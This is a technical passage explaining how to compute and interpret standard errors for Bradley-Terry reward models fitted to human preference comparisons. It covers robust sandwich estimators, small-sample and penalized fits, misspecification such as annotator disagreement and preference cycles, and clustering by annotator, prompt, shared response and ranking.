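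### Small samples and penalized fits

M uses the fitted p, which the fit has already moved toward the observed choices. The errors y − p are therefore a little too small on average, and so is M. Buja and colleagues trace several corrections for linear regression to a 1985 paper by MacKinnon and White. They call the uncorrected estimator HC, for heteroskedasticity-consistent. HC1 multiplies the variance by n/(n − k), where n is the number of observations and k the number of weights. HC2 divides each squared error by 1 − h, where h is the observation's leverage, a measure of how strongly it affects its own fitted value. HC3 divides each squared error by (1 − h)², which is equivalent to using the error the observation would have if it were left out of the fit.

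For a linear reward model, the corresponding leverage is h = p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z. The leverages add up to k, so they are small on average when comparisons far outnumber weights. In the worked example they are 0.002 for z = 1 and 0.008 for z = 3, and all the versions give 0.089.

Rare features can have high leverage even in a large data set. Suppose a model has 20 weights and 10,000 comparisons, but only ten of the comparisons are between a response with a legal disclaimer and one without. If the responses in these ten differ in no other feature, and annotators prefer the response with the disclaimer in eight, each of the ten comparisons has a leverage of 0.1. The uncorrected standard error of the disclaimer's weight is 0.79. HC1 leaves it at 0.79 because its correction depends only on the total numbers of comparisons and weights. HC2 gives 0.83 and HC3 gives 0.88.

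These corrections are only approximate for logistic regression. In linear regression the outer matrices depend only on the features, but here H also depends on the fitted probabilities, so it is subject to estimation error. With ten relevant comparisons, the normal approximation is also rough. For linear regression, Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely using the Bell-McCaffrey adjustment, which replaces the normal distribution with a wider t-distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the features.

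The corrections can differ widely when there are thousands of features. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, the average leverage is 0.41. HC1 multiplies the standard errors by 1.30, while HC3 multiplies them by about 1.69 if all leverages are equal. This gap is a sign that the large-sample theory behind all these estimates no longer applies.

The sandwich standard error can also depend on how the data set stores the choices. Some software accepts a single row for "260 wins in 400" and treats the row as one observation when computing M. It then adds up the 400 score contributions before squaring, and because they sum to zero at the fitted value, the sandwich standard error is zero instead of the 0.105 obtained with one row per choice. With the two groups of the worked example stored as two rows, it would be 0.113 instead of 0.089. The model-based standard error is the same in either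 format.

A ridge penalty changes the outer matrices but not the formula for M. The score equation becomes S(θ̂) − λθ̂ = 0, and its curvature is H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty has no randomness of its own, so the variance is

(H + λI)⁻¹M(H + λI)⁻¹.

In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, a true weight of 1 and λ = 5, inverting H + λ gave a standard error of 0.19. The sandwich formula gives 0.17, which is the actual spread of the penalized estimate over repeated studies. But the estimate still averages 0.80 instead of 1, so the narrower interval covers the true weight less often, about 79% of the time instead of about 85%.

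### The wrong parameter

The penalized example illustrates a general objection that the statistician David Freedman raised in 2006. His essay, republished as *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009), is mainly about yes-or-no outcomes. Freedman argues that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may give the right variance, but the parameters probably mean little except as descriptive statistics, so he saw little reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

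The example with cited sources supports him. The sandwich estimator raises the standard error from 0.083 to 0.089, but the model still predicts that annotators will choose a better-sourced response 63% of the time, when they choose it 75% of the time. Collecting more data would narrow the interval around 0.549 but would not correct this error.

King and Roberts (2015) extend this objection in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*. They argue that if a model is wrong enough to make the classical and robust standard errors differ, it is very optimistic to assume that everything else is unbiased. Researchers who find a gap should therefore look for a better model. This check is unreliable for independent yes-or-no choices, because a seriously wrong model can produce no gap, as in the example with questions and stories.

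Buja and colleagues reply that flawed models are unavoidable, and that the parameter of a best approximation is not wrong in itself but needs a useful interpretation. For linear regression, they show that a slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of data points, whether or not the true relationship is linear. The fitted weight in the worked example is similarly an average of the two groups' own weights, with 14% of the emphasis on the first group's 1.10 and 86% on the second group's 0.46, though whether this average is useful depends on the question.

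Researchers can also choose the best-fitting parameter as their target from the start. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Chatbot Arena* to rank language models. They define the scores as the numbers that minimize expected prediction loss when every pair of models is equally common. This definition makes sense even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. They use sandwich intervals for the scores.

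The definition's choice of equally common pairs affects the best-fitting values when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two results would predict 84% for the third. With equally common pairs, the best-fitting difference between A and C is 1.15. If the pairs A–B and B–C are ten times as common as A–C, it is 1.57. The site collects more votes on closely matched models, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by 1 divided by the probability of selecting its pair.

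Weights of this kind make the sandwich estimator necessary even when the preference model is correct. Doubling all the weights doubles H and so halves the model-based variance, although the data contain no new information. It also multiplies M by four, because M contains squared weights, so the sandwich variance stays the same.

This reply works for a ranking because the comparisons come from the population that the ranking summarizes. It fails when a developer uses the fitted reward to judge new responses from a different population. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no Bradley-Terry model reproduces the preferences, the best Bradley-Terry reward depends on the distribution of the compared responses. In the example with cited sources, the same annotators with the same choice probabilities would give a weight of 0.68 instead of 0.549 if 300 comparisons had z = 1 and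 100 had z = 3. The interval around 0.549 does not account for this change.

*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) uses this dependence to define misspecification for any type of regression. Under this definition, a parameter is well specified if its value does not depend on where in the feature space the data come from. To check this, one can refit the model with extra weight on different values of a feature and see whether the coefficient changes. In the example, moving all the weight from z = 1 to z = 3 would lower the coefficient from 1.10 to 0.46.

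A developer who knows where the reward will be used can weight the comparisons to match that population, much as Chiang and colleagues do for pairs of models. Weighting only works if the data include every relevant kind of comparison. If the new responses differ by six sources but those in the data differ by at most three, weighting cannot supply the missing information. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it shifts the language model toward responses with a high fitted reward. The population of new responses then depends on θ̂, so the developer cannot fix the target population before fitting the reward.

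## How preference models are wrong, and what the interval then covers

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference model can be wrong in two ways. The reward function may be too simple, for example if it gives length a single weight when people want short answers and long stories. Or no reward function may explain the choices, because σ has the wrong shape or because preferences cannot be reduced to a difference between two numbers. In both cases, a valid 95% interval covers the best-fitting parameter in 95% of studies, but it may almost never cover the quantity the developer wanted to know.

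### Departures from the model

The table below shows the effects of several departures from the preference model in one setting. Response a cites one more source than b in half of the comparisons and three more in the other half. Each comparison comes from a new annotator, so the comparisons are independent. The true weight per source is 1, or 1 on average where annotators differ.

| What annotators do | Choose a at z = 1 | Choose a at z = 3 | Best-fitting weight | Sandwich SE ÷ model-based SE |
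|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 73% | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half have weight 3, half have −1 | 61% | 52% | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Half have weight 2, half guess | 69% | 75% | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| All guess 20% of the time | 68% | 86% | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Add 1 to the reward of the left response, order random | 69% | 93% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Make normal instead of logistic errors | 71% | 95% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
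| Vote in threes, majority counts | 82% | 99% | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Every departure from the model moves the best-fitting weight, but none changes the standard error by more than 4%, because the mean of a yes-or-no choice determines its variance. With 2,000 comparisons and half the annotators guessing, a typical interval runs from 0.37 to 0.47. The interval covers the best-fitting weight of 0.42 in about 95% of studies, but covers the true weight of 1 in practically none.

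When annotators want different things, the fit reflects how many people prefer a response, not how strongly. In the second row, people who like sources have a weight of 3 and people who dislike them a weight of −1. At z = 3, nearly everyone who likes sources chooses a and nearly everyone who dislikes them chooses b, so the vote is almost even and the fitted weight is close to zero.

Developers who collect several votes on a pair often keep only the majority label, which pushes the weight up instead. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares Bradley-Terry models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels, and the majority labels produced larger reward differences. For models trained on MultiPref, a data set with several annotators per comparison, majority labels lowered the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities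 from 0.209 to 0.194 on the RewardBench benchmark. On the PPE-P benchmark, they raised it from 0.236 to 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would score.

Annotators also differ in how carefully they choose. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to check facts and relabel a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. Site users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b 81% of the time, while the students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score difference is 1.46 for the users and 2.13 and 1.89 for the students. The researchers attribute most of the gap in agreement to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. However, guessing is hard to distinguish from indifference. The third row of the table would be the same if the guessers read carefully but did not care about sources.

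Some answers may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. In one data set of harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the effect on comparisons is unknown, because these were ratings. Pure guessing between two responses would weaken a majority but not reverse it on average. For a reversal, the inconsistent annotators would have to favor one side, and removing them would then change whose preferences the reward describes.

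The order of the responses matters less if the developer randomizes it. In the table, a strong bias toward the left response lowers the weight only to 0.85, and adding an intercept for the left side removes the problem. If the better-sourced response were always on the left, the log-odds at z = 1 would be 2 instead of 1, and the data could not separate the effect of position from the effect of sourcing at that value of z.

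Leaving length out of the features can do more damage. Suppose annotators care only about length, with a weight of 0.5, and the differences in length and number of sources have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9. A model without length then gives sources a weight of about 0.45. Adjusting for length can also change the result of an evaluation. When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, the training method ORPO beat its baseline 54% of the time before the adjustment and 76% after. These figures reflect an automated judge's preferences, not human annotators', and adjusting for length cannot show whether a preference for longer answers is a bias or a real wish for more detail.

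How ties are handled changes both the parameter being estimated and the variance of the estimate. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare one pair, and 420 choose a, 180 choose b and 400 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives a reward difference of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.089. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives 0.49. The model-based standard error is then 0.065, but the sandwich standard error is only 0.049, because outcomes that include halves vary less than yes-or-no choices with the same mean. If annotators had to choose and tossed a coin when undecided, the expected estimate would still be about 0.49, and 0.065 would be the right standard error. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a separate parameter for ties to the Bradley-Terry model, which avoids choosing between these conventions but adds an assumption about when people see no difference.

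The shape of σ matters mainly at its ends. Normal errors with the same standard deviation give nearly the same fit, but a ceiling on the choice probability changes it. If annotators guess 20% of the time, the effect is the same as flipping 10% of labels, and the choice probability stays below 90% however large the reward difference is. The fitted weight of 0.64 instead predicts a choice probability of 98% at z = 6. Ye and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of training methods that assume some labels are flipped. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, these methods worked best with an assumed flip rate of 10%. This is only indirect evidence of a ceiling, because a setting can improve training for other reasons.

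### A cycle

Preferences can also be intransitive. Experiments since the 1950s have found individuals who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A group's majority preferences can form such a cycle even if no individual's preferences do. If three equally large groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

Suppose each of these majorities is 70% and annotators compare all three pairs equally often. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the 95% interval for the difference in reward between A and B extends 0.10 on either side of the estimate, and with 100,000 it extends 0.01. More data narrows the interval around zero, but each predicted probability remains wrong by 20 percentage points.

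Now suppose A–B comparisons are ten times as common as each of the others. The cycle treats C symmetrically, since C beats A as often as B beats C, so the fit places C halfway between A and B. If A leads B by d, the lead solves

10(0.70 − σ(d)) + (0.30 − σ(d/2)) = 0,

which gives d = 0.71. The model now predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, when the truth is 30%.

Only the mix of pairs has changed; everyone's preferences are the same. With 10,000 comparisons of A and B and 1,000 of each other pair, the interval for the lead runs from about 0.67 to 0.75. The model-based and sandwich standard errors are 0.021 and 0.020, so comparing them does not reveal that the lead depends on the mix. Refitting the model to resampled data would not reveal this either, because the resampled data keep roughly the same mix. Weighting the pairs can restore a chosen mix, but the developer still has to decide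 which mix defines the reward.

### Letting consistency vary

One repair is to describe the departure and estimate it along with the reward. Liu and colleagues do this for annotators who differ in consistency. If u describes the annotator's background, their model is

P(y = 1) = σ(c(u)·θ·z), with c(u) = ψ₀(u) + γ·ψ(u).

The functions ψ₀ and ψ are known, and the data determine θ and γ. An annotator with c = 2 follows the reward differences more reliably than one with c = 1. An annotator with c = 0 guesses, and one with a negative c tends to choose the response with the lower reward.

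The log-likelihood is concave in θ when γ is fixed, and in γ when θ is fixed, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between a gradient step for θ and one for γ. The convergence proof requires a starting point close enough to the true parameter values. After enough steps, the estimates have the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimates.

Estimating γ costs precision. Divide the information matrix into a block H_θθ for the reward, a block H_γγ for consistency and a block H_θγ for the overlap between them. The variance of the estimated θ is then

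(H_θθ − H_θγ H_γγ⁻¹ H_γθ)⁻¹.

The subtracted term is the information about θ that is lost because γ must also be estimated. For example, suppose two groups each make 100 comparisons with z = 1 and choose a in 70 of them. If both groups are known to have consistency c = 1, the information about θ is 200 × 0.21 = 42 and the standard error is 0.15. If the second group's consistency is unknown, the subtracted term is 21 and the standard error rises to 0.22. The first group alone would give the same standard error, because the second group's choices determine only the product of its consistency and the reward weight. With several features, the second group would still help estimate the ratios between weights.

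Liu and colleagues checked their intervals in 2,000 simulated studies with three reward weights and two consistency weights. Average coverage for the parameters was 0.958, 0.948 and 0.952 with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons. For the rewards of four individual responses, coverage was between 0.917 and 0.943 with 200 comparisons and about 0.92 with 400, and it reached about 0.95 only with 600. A shortfall of three points is too large to be simulation noise.

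The simulations generate choices from the same model that the method fits, and all samples are independent. They show that the formula works and roughly how much data it takes to fit five parameters, but they do not test what happens when consistency varies in some other way or when annotators disagree about what is good.

Disagreement is a particular problem because the model has only one reward. If most annotators like detailed answers and a minority likes short ones, the fit can make the minority look inconsistent, or even give it a negative c. This affects how to read the results for PRISM, where the researchers fitted the model to comparisons they built from annotators' scores. People somewhat familiar with language models had a consistency coefficient 0.203 above the baseline group's (interval 0.196 to 0.210). They may have judged more carefully, or their tastes may have been closer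 to the majority's. The narrow interval also depends on treating 42,306 comparisons by at most 1,500 people as independent.

### The same target with less variance

Ye and colleagues keep the simple reward model and its best-fitting parameter but reduce the variance of the estimate. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), relies on a developer being able to generate unlimited new responses to a prompt, although labeling them costs money.

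A score contribution has two parts:

(y − p)z = (y − π)z + (π − p)z.

The term (y − π)z is the randomness of the choice, and (π − p)z is the model's error, which varies with the pair of responses the annotator saw. VRPO first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to estimate π. It then subtracts the auxiliary model's expected loss for the observed pair and adds its average expected loss over newly generated pairs for the same prompt. If the auxiliary model is accurate, this replaces (π − p)z with its average for that prompt.

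The gain is zero when the simple model is correct, because then π = p and there is nothing to average. It can also be small when the model is wrong. In the earlier example with a fitted weight of 0.549, model error contributed 2.7 of the total score variance of 165.4. If every prompt could produce both kinds of pair equally often, removing this part would lower the standard error from 0.0887 to 0.0880. In the example with questions and stories, the gain is zero because the model error depends on the kind of prompt, which new responses do not change.

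Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In experiments on the Helpful and Harmless data, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time. Win rates do not measure the variance of an estimate, so they cannot show how much of this gain comes from the mechanism in the theorem.

The method also depends on knowing the distribution that generated the original responses. If the developer assumes the wrong one, the added and subtracted terms no longer cancel, and the best-fitting parameter can change. On a summarization data set, the researchers had only an approximate version of the original language model. The improvement over DPO was smaller there, which they attribute mainly to the mismatch.

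Ye and colleagues split the reward lost by using the fitted model into model error, which remains even at the best-fitting parameter, and a part that grows with the variance of the estimate. VRPO reduces only the second part, so it gives a narrower interval for the same best-fitting parameter.

### A score that does not need transitivity

For a fixed set of items, a developer can define the score directly from the pairwise choice probabilities. Chiang and colleagues propose such a nonparametric Bradley-Terry score for language models, as an extension of the score they use for their ranking. It starts at a reference model, follows chains of comparisons to the model of interest, adds up the log-odds along each chain and averages over the chains. This simplifies to an average over routes with one intermediate stop:

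score of m = average over k ≠ m of [log-odds that k beats the reference + log-odds that m beats k].

When k is the reference, the first term is zero and the route is direct. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every route gives the same sum, and the score equals the usual one. The score is still defined when the model fails, as long as every choice probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The number of comparisons per pair affects how precisely the score is estimated but not the value being estimated, so sampling A–B ten times as often would no longer change that value.

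However, the choice of reference can change the ranking. In the 70% cycle, each log-odds is 0.85 or −0.85. With A as the reference, the direct route to B gives −0.85 and the route through C gives 0.85 + 0.85, so B's score is their average, 0.42. C scores −0.42 and A scores zero, which makes the order B, A, C. The order is C, B, A with B as the reference and A, C, B with C as the reference. Given 1,000 comparisons per pair, the interval for B's score with A as the reference runs from 0.31 to 0.54. It excludes zero, although the cycle gives no reason to rank B above A.

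Averaging each model's log-odds against all the others would avoid this dependence and give all three a score of zero. But both definitions need data on every pair, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 language models, and ordinary reward-model data lack most of these pairs.

### A variance for each response

Another extension describes how much people disagree about each response. In a Gaussian reward model, people's impressions of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

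P(y = 1) = Φ((r_a − r_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)).

The standard deviation s measures variation in people's judgments, not error in the estimate.

Comparisons alone do not identify the means r and standard deviations s. Adding a constant to all the means leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. A mean difference of 1 with both standard deviations equal to 2 gives the response with the higher mean a 64% chance of being preferred, as does a mean difference of 0.25 with both equal to 0.5.

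Even with a zero point and a scale fixed, estimating each response's mean and standard deviation requires many overlapping pairs. With four responses, six numbers remain unknown, and comparing every pair gives only six probabilities. Reward-model data rarely have such overlap, so the fit must rely on shared features. Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian model trained only on comparisons produced strongly correlated means and standard deviations.

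They propose adding two labels per response, which they call anchors. One records whether the response exceeds a low quality threshold τ₁ and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and v₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and v₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(v₁ − v₂) and r = τ₁ + s·v₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, r is 0.5 and s is 0.5. If the shares for a second response are 60% and 40%, r is still 0.5 but s is about 2. People disagree much more about the second response, although its average is the same.

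This argument requires anchor labels that reflect the same variation between people as the comparisons. The data sets had no such labels, so Fang and colleagues created labels by applying two thresholds to scores from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. Because a fixed score always gives the same response the same labels, the fitted s can partly measure how hard the score is to predict from the features, rather than how much people disagree.

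Models trained on MultiPref with anchors scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry and 73% for an unanchored Gaussian model. None of the baselines received the anchor labels, so the gain could come from the judge's extra information rather than from identifying the variance. On PPE-P, the anchored model with one of the judges scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The theory gives a rate at which the errors in r and s shrink, limited by the scarcer of the two kinds of data, but it gives no standard error for r or s.

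### Detecting misspecification

When annotators compare the same pairs repeatedly, the most direct test is to compare the observed choice shares with the fitted probabilities. The cycle has three observed shares and the model has two free reward differences, so a chi-square test has one degree of freedom. If each pair has ten comparisons and splits 7–3, the p-value is about 0.03. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the same shares would rule out the model. If each response appears in only one pair, the data cannot contain a cycle, and testing for one requires grouping responses by their features.

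A developer can also add a term to the model and test whether it is zero. In the example with questions and stories, separate length weights for the two kinds of prompt would differ by more than 40 standard errors, although White's comparison of M and H does not detect the problem. The same test works for a left-side intercept or a curved effect of length. It detects only departures that someone thought to include, or similar ones. With enough data, the test will also reject models whose errors are too small to matter, so the size of the added term is more useful than its p-value.

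Other tests target individual annotators. Chiang and colleagues compare each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and combine the resulting p-values. With the stricter of two settings, their test flagged 13 of 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and one of 25 ordinary users. A test like this can miss people who behave strangely only some of the time, and it can flag a careful person with unusual taste.

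Researchers need to ask the same person the same question again to separate carelessness from unusual taste. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in later sessions, rewording them and randomizing their order. Some inconsistency is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model. If each choice is an independent draw with a 70% chance of picking a, two answers by the same person agree 58% of the time. Agreement well below the level the fitted probabilities imply would count against the model, while agreement well above it suggests stable differences between people.

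Annotators can be perfectly consistent and still answer a different question from the one intended. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, and each can repeat their own answers every time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect this problem. Finding it requires comparing how different groups respond to the same items, or asking annotators what they thought the word meant.

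## Comparisons that are not independent

The standard errors computed so far assume that comparisons are independent, but in preference data they usually are not. One annotator makes hundreds of choices with the same tastes. Several annotators may judge responses to one prompt, and a reward model that is wrong about that prompt is wrong in each of those comparisons. The same response may appear in several pairs. An annotator may rank nine responses in one sitting, and the developer then splits the ranking into 36 pairs. Annotators who share an employer, instructions and a schedule may also shift their judgments in the same direction over time.

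The number of comparisons per person differs greatly between data sets. A table by Chiang and colleagues lists 338,704 conversations from 143 users for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and 243,329 from 90,051 users for Chatbot Arena. The public release of the Anthropic data stores each comparison as two conversations, one per response, so users made about 1,200 comparisons each on average, compared with 2.7 on Chatbot Arena.

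### Summing before squaring

The unclustered M contains only the squares of the score contributions and leaves out their covariances. The clustered version first adds up the contributions within each cluster g and then squares the totals:

M = Σ_g S_gS_gᵀ, where S_g = Σ s over the comparisons in cluster g.

The sandwich formula H⁻¹MH⁻¹ stays the same, but M is now computed by squaring each cluster's total score, which includes the product of every two contributions from that cluster. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that this allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster but requires the scores of different clusters to be uncorrelated. It also notes that a cluster of n observations has n² − n such products, so in a large cluster even tiny correlations can add up to a large error.

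Suppose five annotators each made 20 of the 100 comparisons and chose the response with a source 18, 18, 17, 9 and 8 times, for a total of 70. The model predicts 14 for each annotator, so their total scores are +4, +4, +3, −5 and −6. The squares of these scores add up to 102, whereas the unclustered M is 21. Clustering by annotator therefore raises the standard error from 0.22 to √102/21 = 0.48.

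The ratio 102/21 = 4.9 is an estimate of the design effect, the true variance divided by the variance under independence. For clusters of equal size m and a correlation ρ between any two contributions in a cluster, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians know this formula from Leslie Kish, and economists call it the Moulton factor. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative, which is about 21 here.

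### Correlated scores and correlated labels

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between score contributions, which can differ greatly from the correlation between labels. Swapping the names a and b flips the label but leaves the score contribution (y − p)z the same, because both factors change sign.

Suppose that when two responses are equally good, half the annotators choose the left one 60% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time. If y = 1 means the annotator chose the left response, two labels by the same person have a correlation of 0.04. With 500 comparisons per person, the formula would give a design effect of 21. But if the developer randomizes the order, z is positive as often as negative, so a habit of choosing the left response pushes θ up in some comparisons and down in others. The score contributions are then uncorrelated, and the design effect is 1. It would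 be 21 if the response with more sources were always on the left.

Randomization does not help when θ differs between annotators. Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 0.5 across annotators, the mean of z² is 1, and rewards are close to zero, so every fitted probability is near 50%. An annotator whose θ is u above the average has an expected score contribution of about uz²/4, which has the same sign as u whatever the sign of z. Two contributions from the same annotator therefore have a correlation of about 0.06, even though knowing whether the annotator chose the left response in one comparison does not help predict whether they will in the next.

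The information is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500, so the model-based variance is 0.0004 and the standard error is 0.020. The average weight of 20 randomly drawn people also varies, which adds 0.5²/20 = 0.0125 to the variance. The total variance is 0.0129, so the standard error is about 0.114. The design effect, which is the ratio of the total variance to the model-based variance, is about 32. A nominal 95% interval based on the standard error of 0.020 would cover the true value only about 27% of the time.

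| Annotators | Comparisons each | Model-based SE | Actual SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.063 | 0.128 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.112 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

More comparisons by the same 20 people cannot bring the standard error below 0.5/√20 = 0.112. Spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 200 people reduces the standard error to 0.041.

G annotators provide no more information than G/ρ independent comparisons, however many comparisons they make. At a correlation of 0.06, the limit for 143 people is about 2,400. With the same correlation, the 243,329 votes on Chatbot Arena would provide as much information as about 220,000 independent comparisons. The correlation also differs from one weight to another. If annotators agree that factual errors are bad but disagree about length, the weight on length has the larger design effect.

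Whether differences between annotators count as error depends on whose preferences the reward should describe. If these 20 people were the entire population of interest, repeating the study would involve the same 20 people, and 0.020 would be about right. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) shows for a broad class of estimators that one-way clustering is necessary only if researchers sampled whole clusters or assigned a treatment by cluster. Developers who hire annotators from a larger pool and want the reward to hold for people they didn't hire are sampling clusters.

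### Annotators and prompts together

Clustering by annotator misses the correlation between different people's choices on the same prompt, and clustering by prompt misses the correlation between one person's choices on different prompts. In 2011, the economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed an estimator that allows for both:

M = M_annotator + M_prompt − M_both.

The first two matrices are the usual clustered ones, one by annotator and one by prompt. Pairs of comparisons that share both an annotator and a prompt are counted in each, so subtracting M_both, which clusters by the combination of annotator and prompt, removes the duplicates.

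Suppose the 20 annotators all judge the same 500 pairs, one from each of 500 prompts, with z always 1 or −1, and the weight also varies between prompts, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variation between prompts adds 0.5²/500 = 0.0005 to the variance. Clustering by prompt alone gives a standard error of 0.030, clustering by annotator alone gives 0.114, and two-way clustering gives 0.116. Annotators matter more here only because there are 20 of them and 500 prompts.

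*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the estimator is consistent in a setting that includes nonlinear models, and *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) extends the theory to clusters that differ in kind. According to the second paper, clustering on an unnecessary dimension does no harm in large samples.

In small samples, subtracting M_both can make a variance estimate negative. Suppose two annotators judge the same two prompts. The first annotator's score contributions are +0.5 and −0.5, and the second's are −0.5 and +0.5. Each annotator's total is zero and so is each prompt's, but the four squares in M_both add up to 1, so M is −1. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) notes that numerical problems with these formulas tend to arise when clusters are few, small or unbalanced, which is when robust inference is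 most needed. When the target is a finite population, *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* finds that the two-way estimator can also be too small on average, although the one-way estimator is usually too large.

### Comparisons that share a response

Shared responses create overlapping clusters. The comparison of A with B is related to the comparison of B with C, which is related to the comparison of C with D, but the first and the last have no response in common. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, developed a sandwich estimator for data of this kind, such as conflicts between pairs of countries. It includes the product of every two observations that share a member. For comparisons, this amounts to

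M = Σ_i R_iR_iᵀ − M_pair,

where R_i is the total score of all comparisons that involve response i. Comparisons of the same two responses appear in two of these totals, and subtracting M_pair, which has one cluster per pair of responses, corrects for that.

Comparisons that share a response have correlated errors when that response is better than its features indicate, for example because it contains a good joke that no feature records. Annotators then choose the response more often than the model predicts in every pair that includes it, and the fit attributes this to whatever features set it apart from its opponents. If it is longer than all of them, each comparison pushes up the weight on length. If the preference model is correct and different people judge A against B and B against C, the errors are independent even though both comparisons include B.

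Aronow and colleagues tested their estimator in simulated linear regressions with 20 to 150 units, each paired with all the others. Standard errors that ignored the shared units were far too small, while those from their estimator were reliable with about 50 to 100 units. Reliability therefore depends on the number of units, even though 150 units give 11,175 pairs.

In reward-model data, each response normally belongs to one prompt, so clustering by prompt already accounts for correlation between comparisons that share a response. The separate estimator is more useful when the compared items recur across prompts, as language models do on Chatbot Arena. An analyst who used 243,329 votes to estimate how a model's size affects its reward would have only 50 models, which is at the lower end of the range where the estimator worked well. A ranking with a separate score for every model avoids the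 problem, because each score includes whatever features such as size miss.

### One ranking, many pairs

Ranking K responses takes less work than judging all K(K − 1)/2 pairs separately, but it provides less information. Suppose the responses have equal rewards, so all orders are equally likely. If A ranks above B, A is more likely to rank high, so the chance that it also ranks above C rises from one half to two thirds.

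The effect on the variance follows from grouping the score contributions by response. Each pair adds half the winner's features and subtracts half the loser's. If response i ranks above w_i others, the total score is therefore

S = Σ_i (w_i − (K − 1)/2) φ_i.

In a random ranking, w_i is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K − 1, so its variance is (K² − 1)/12. All the w's add up to a fixed number, which gives any two of them a covariance of −(K + 1)/12. Putting these into the variance of S gives

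Var(S) = (K + 1)/12 × Σ zzᵀ,

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the pairs were independent, the variance would be ¼ Σ zzᵀ. The design effect is the ratio of the two:

(K + 1)/3.

For a ranking of K responses, the variance inflation factor is (K + 1)/3, which is 1 for a single pair, 5/3 for four responses and 10/3 for nine. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine therefore carry only as much information as 10.8 independent comparisons, and the correct standard error is 1.83 times the model-based one. As K grows, the number of pairs grows with K², but the information grows only roughly with K. The formula is exact only when the responses have equal rewards. Clustering by ranking accounts for the dependence whether or not the rewards are equal. Clustering by annotator or by prompt does too, because each ranking has one annotator and one prompt.

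OpenAI dealt with this dependence in 2022 when it trained InstructGPT on rankings of four to nine responses. Shuffling all the pairs into one data set made the reward model overfit within a single pass, so the researchers kept all the pairs from each ranking in the same training step. This addressed the overfitting but did not provide a standard error. Their loss also averaged over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of four responses had as much weight as a ranking of nine, although the longer one carries three times as much information by the formula above.

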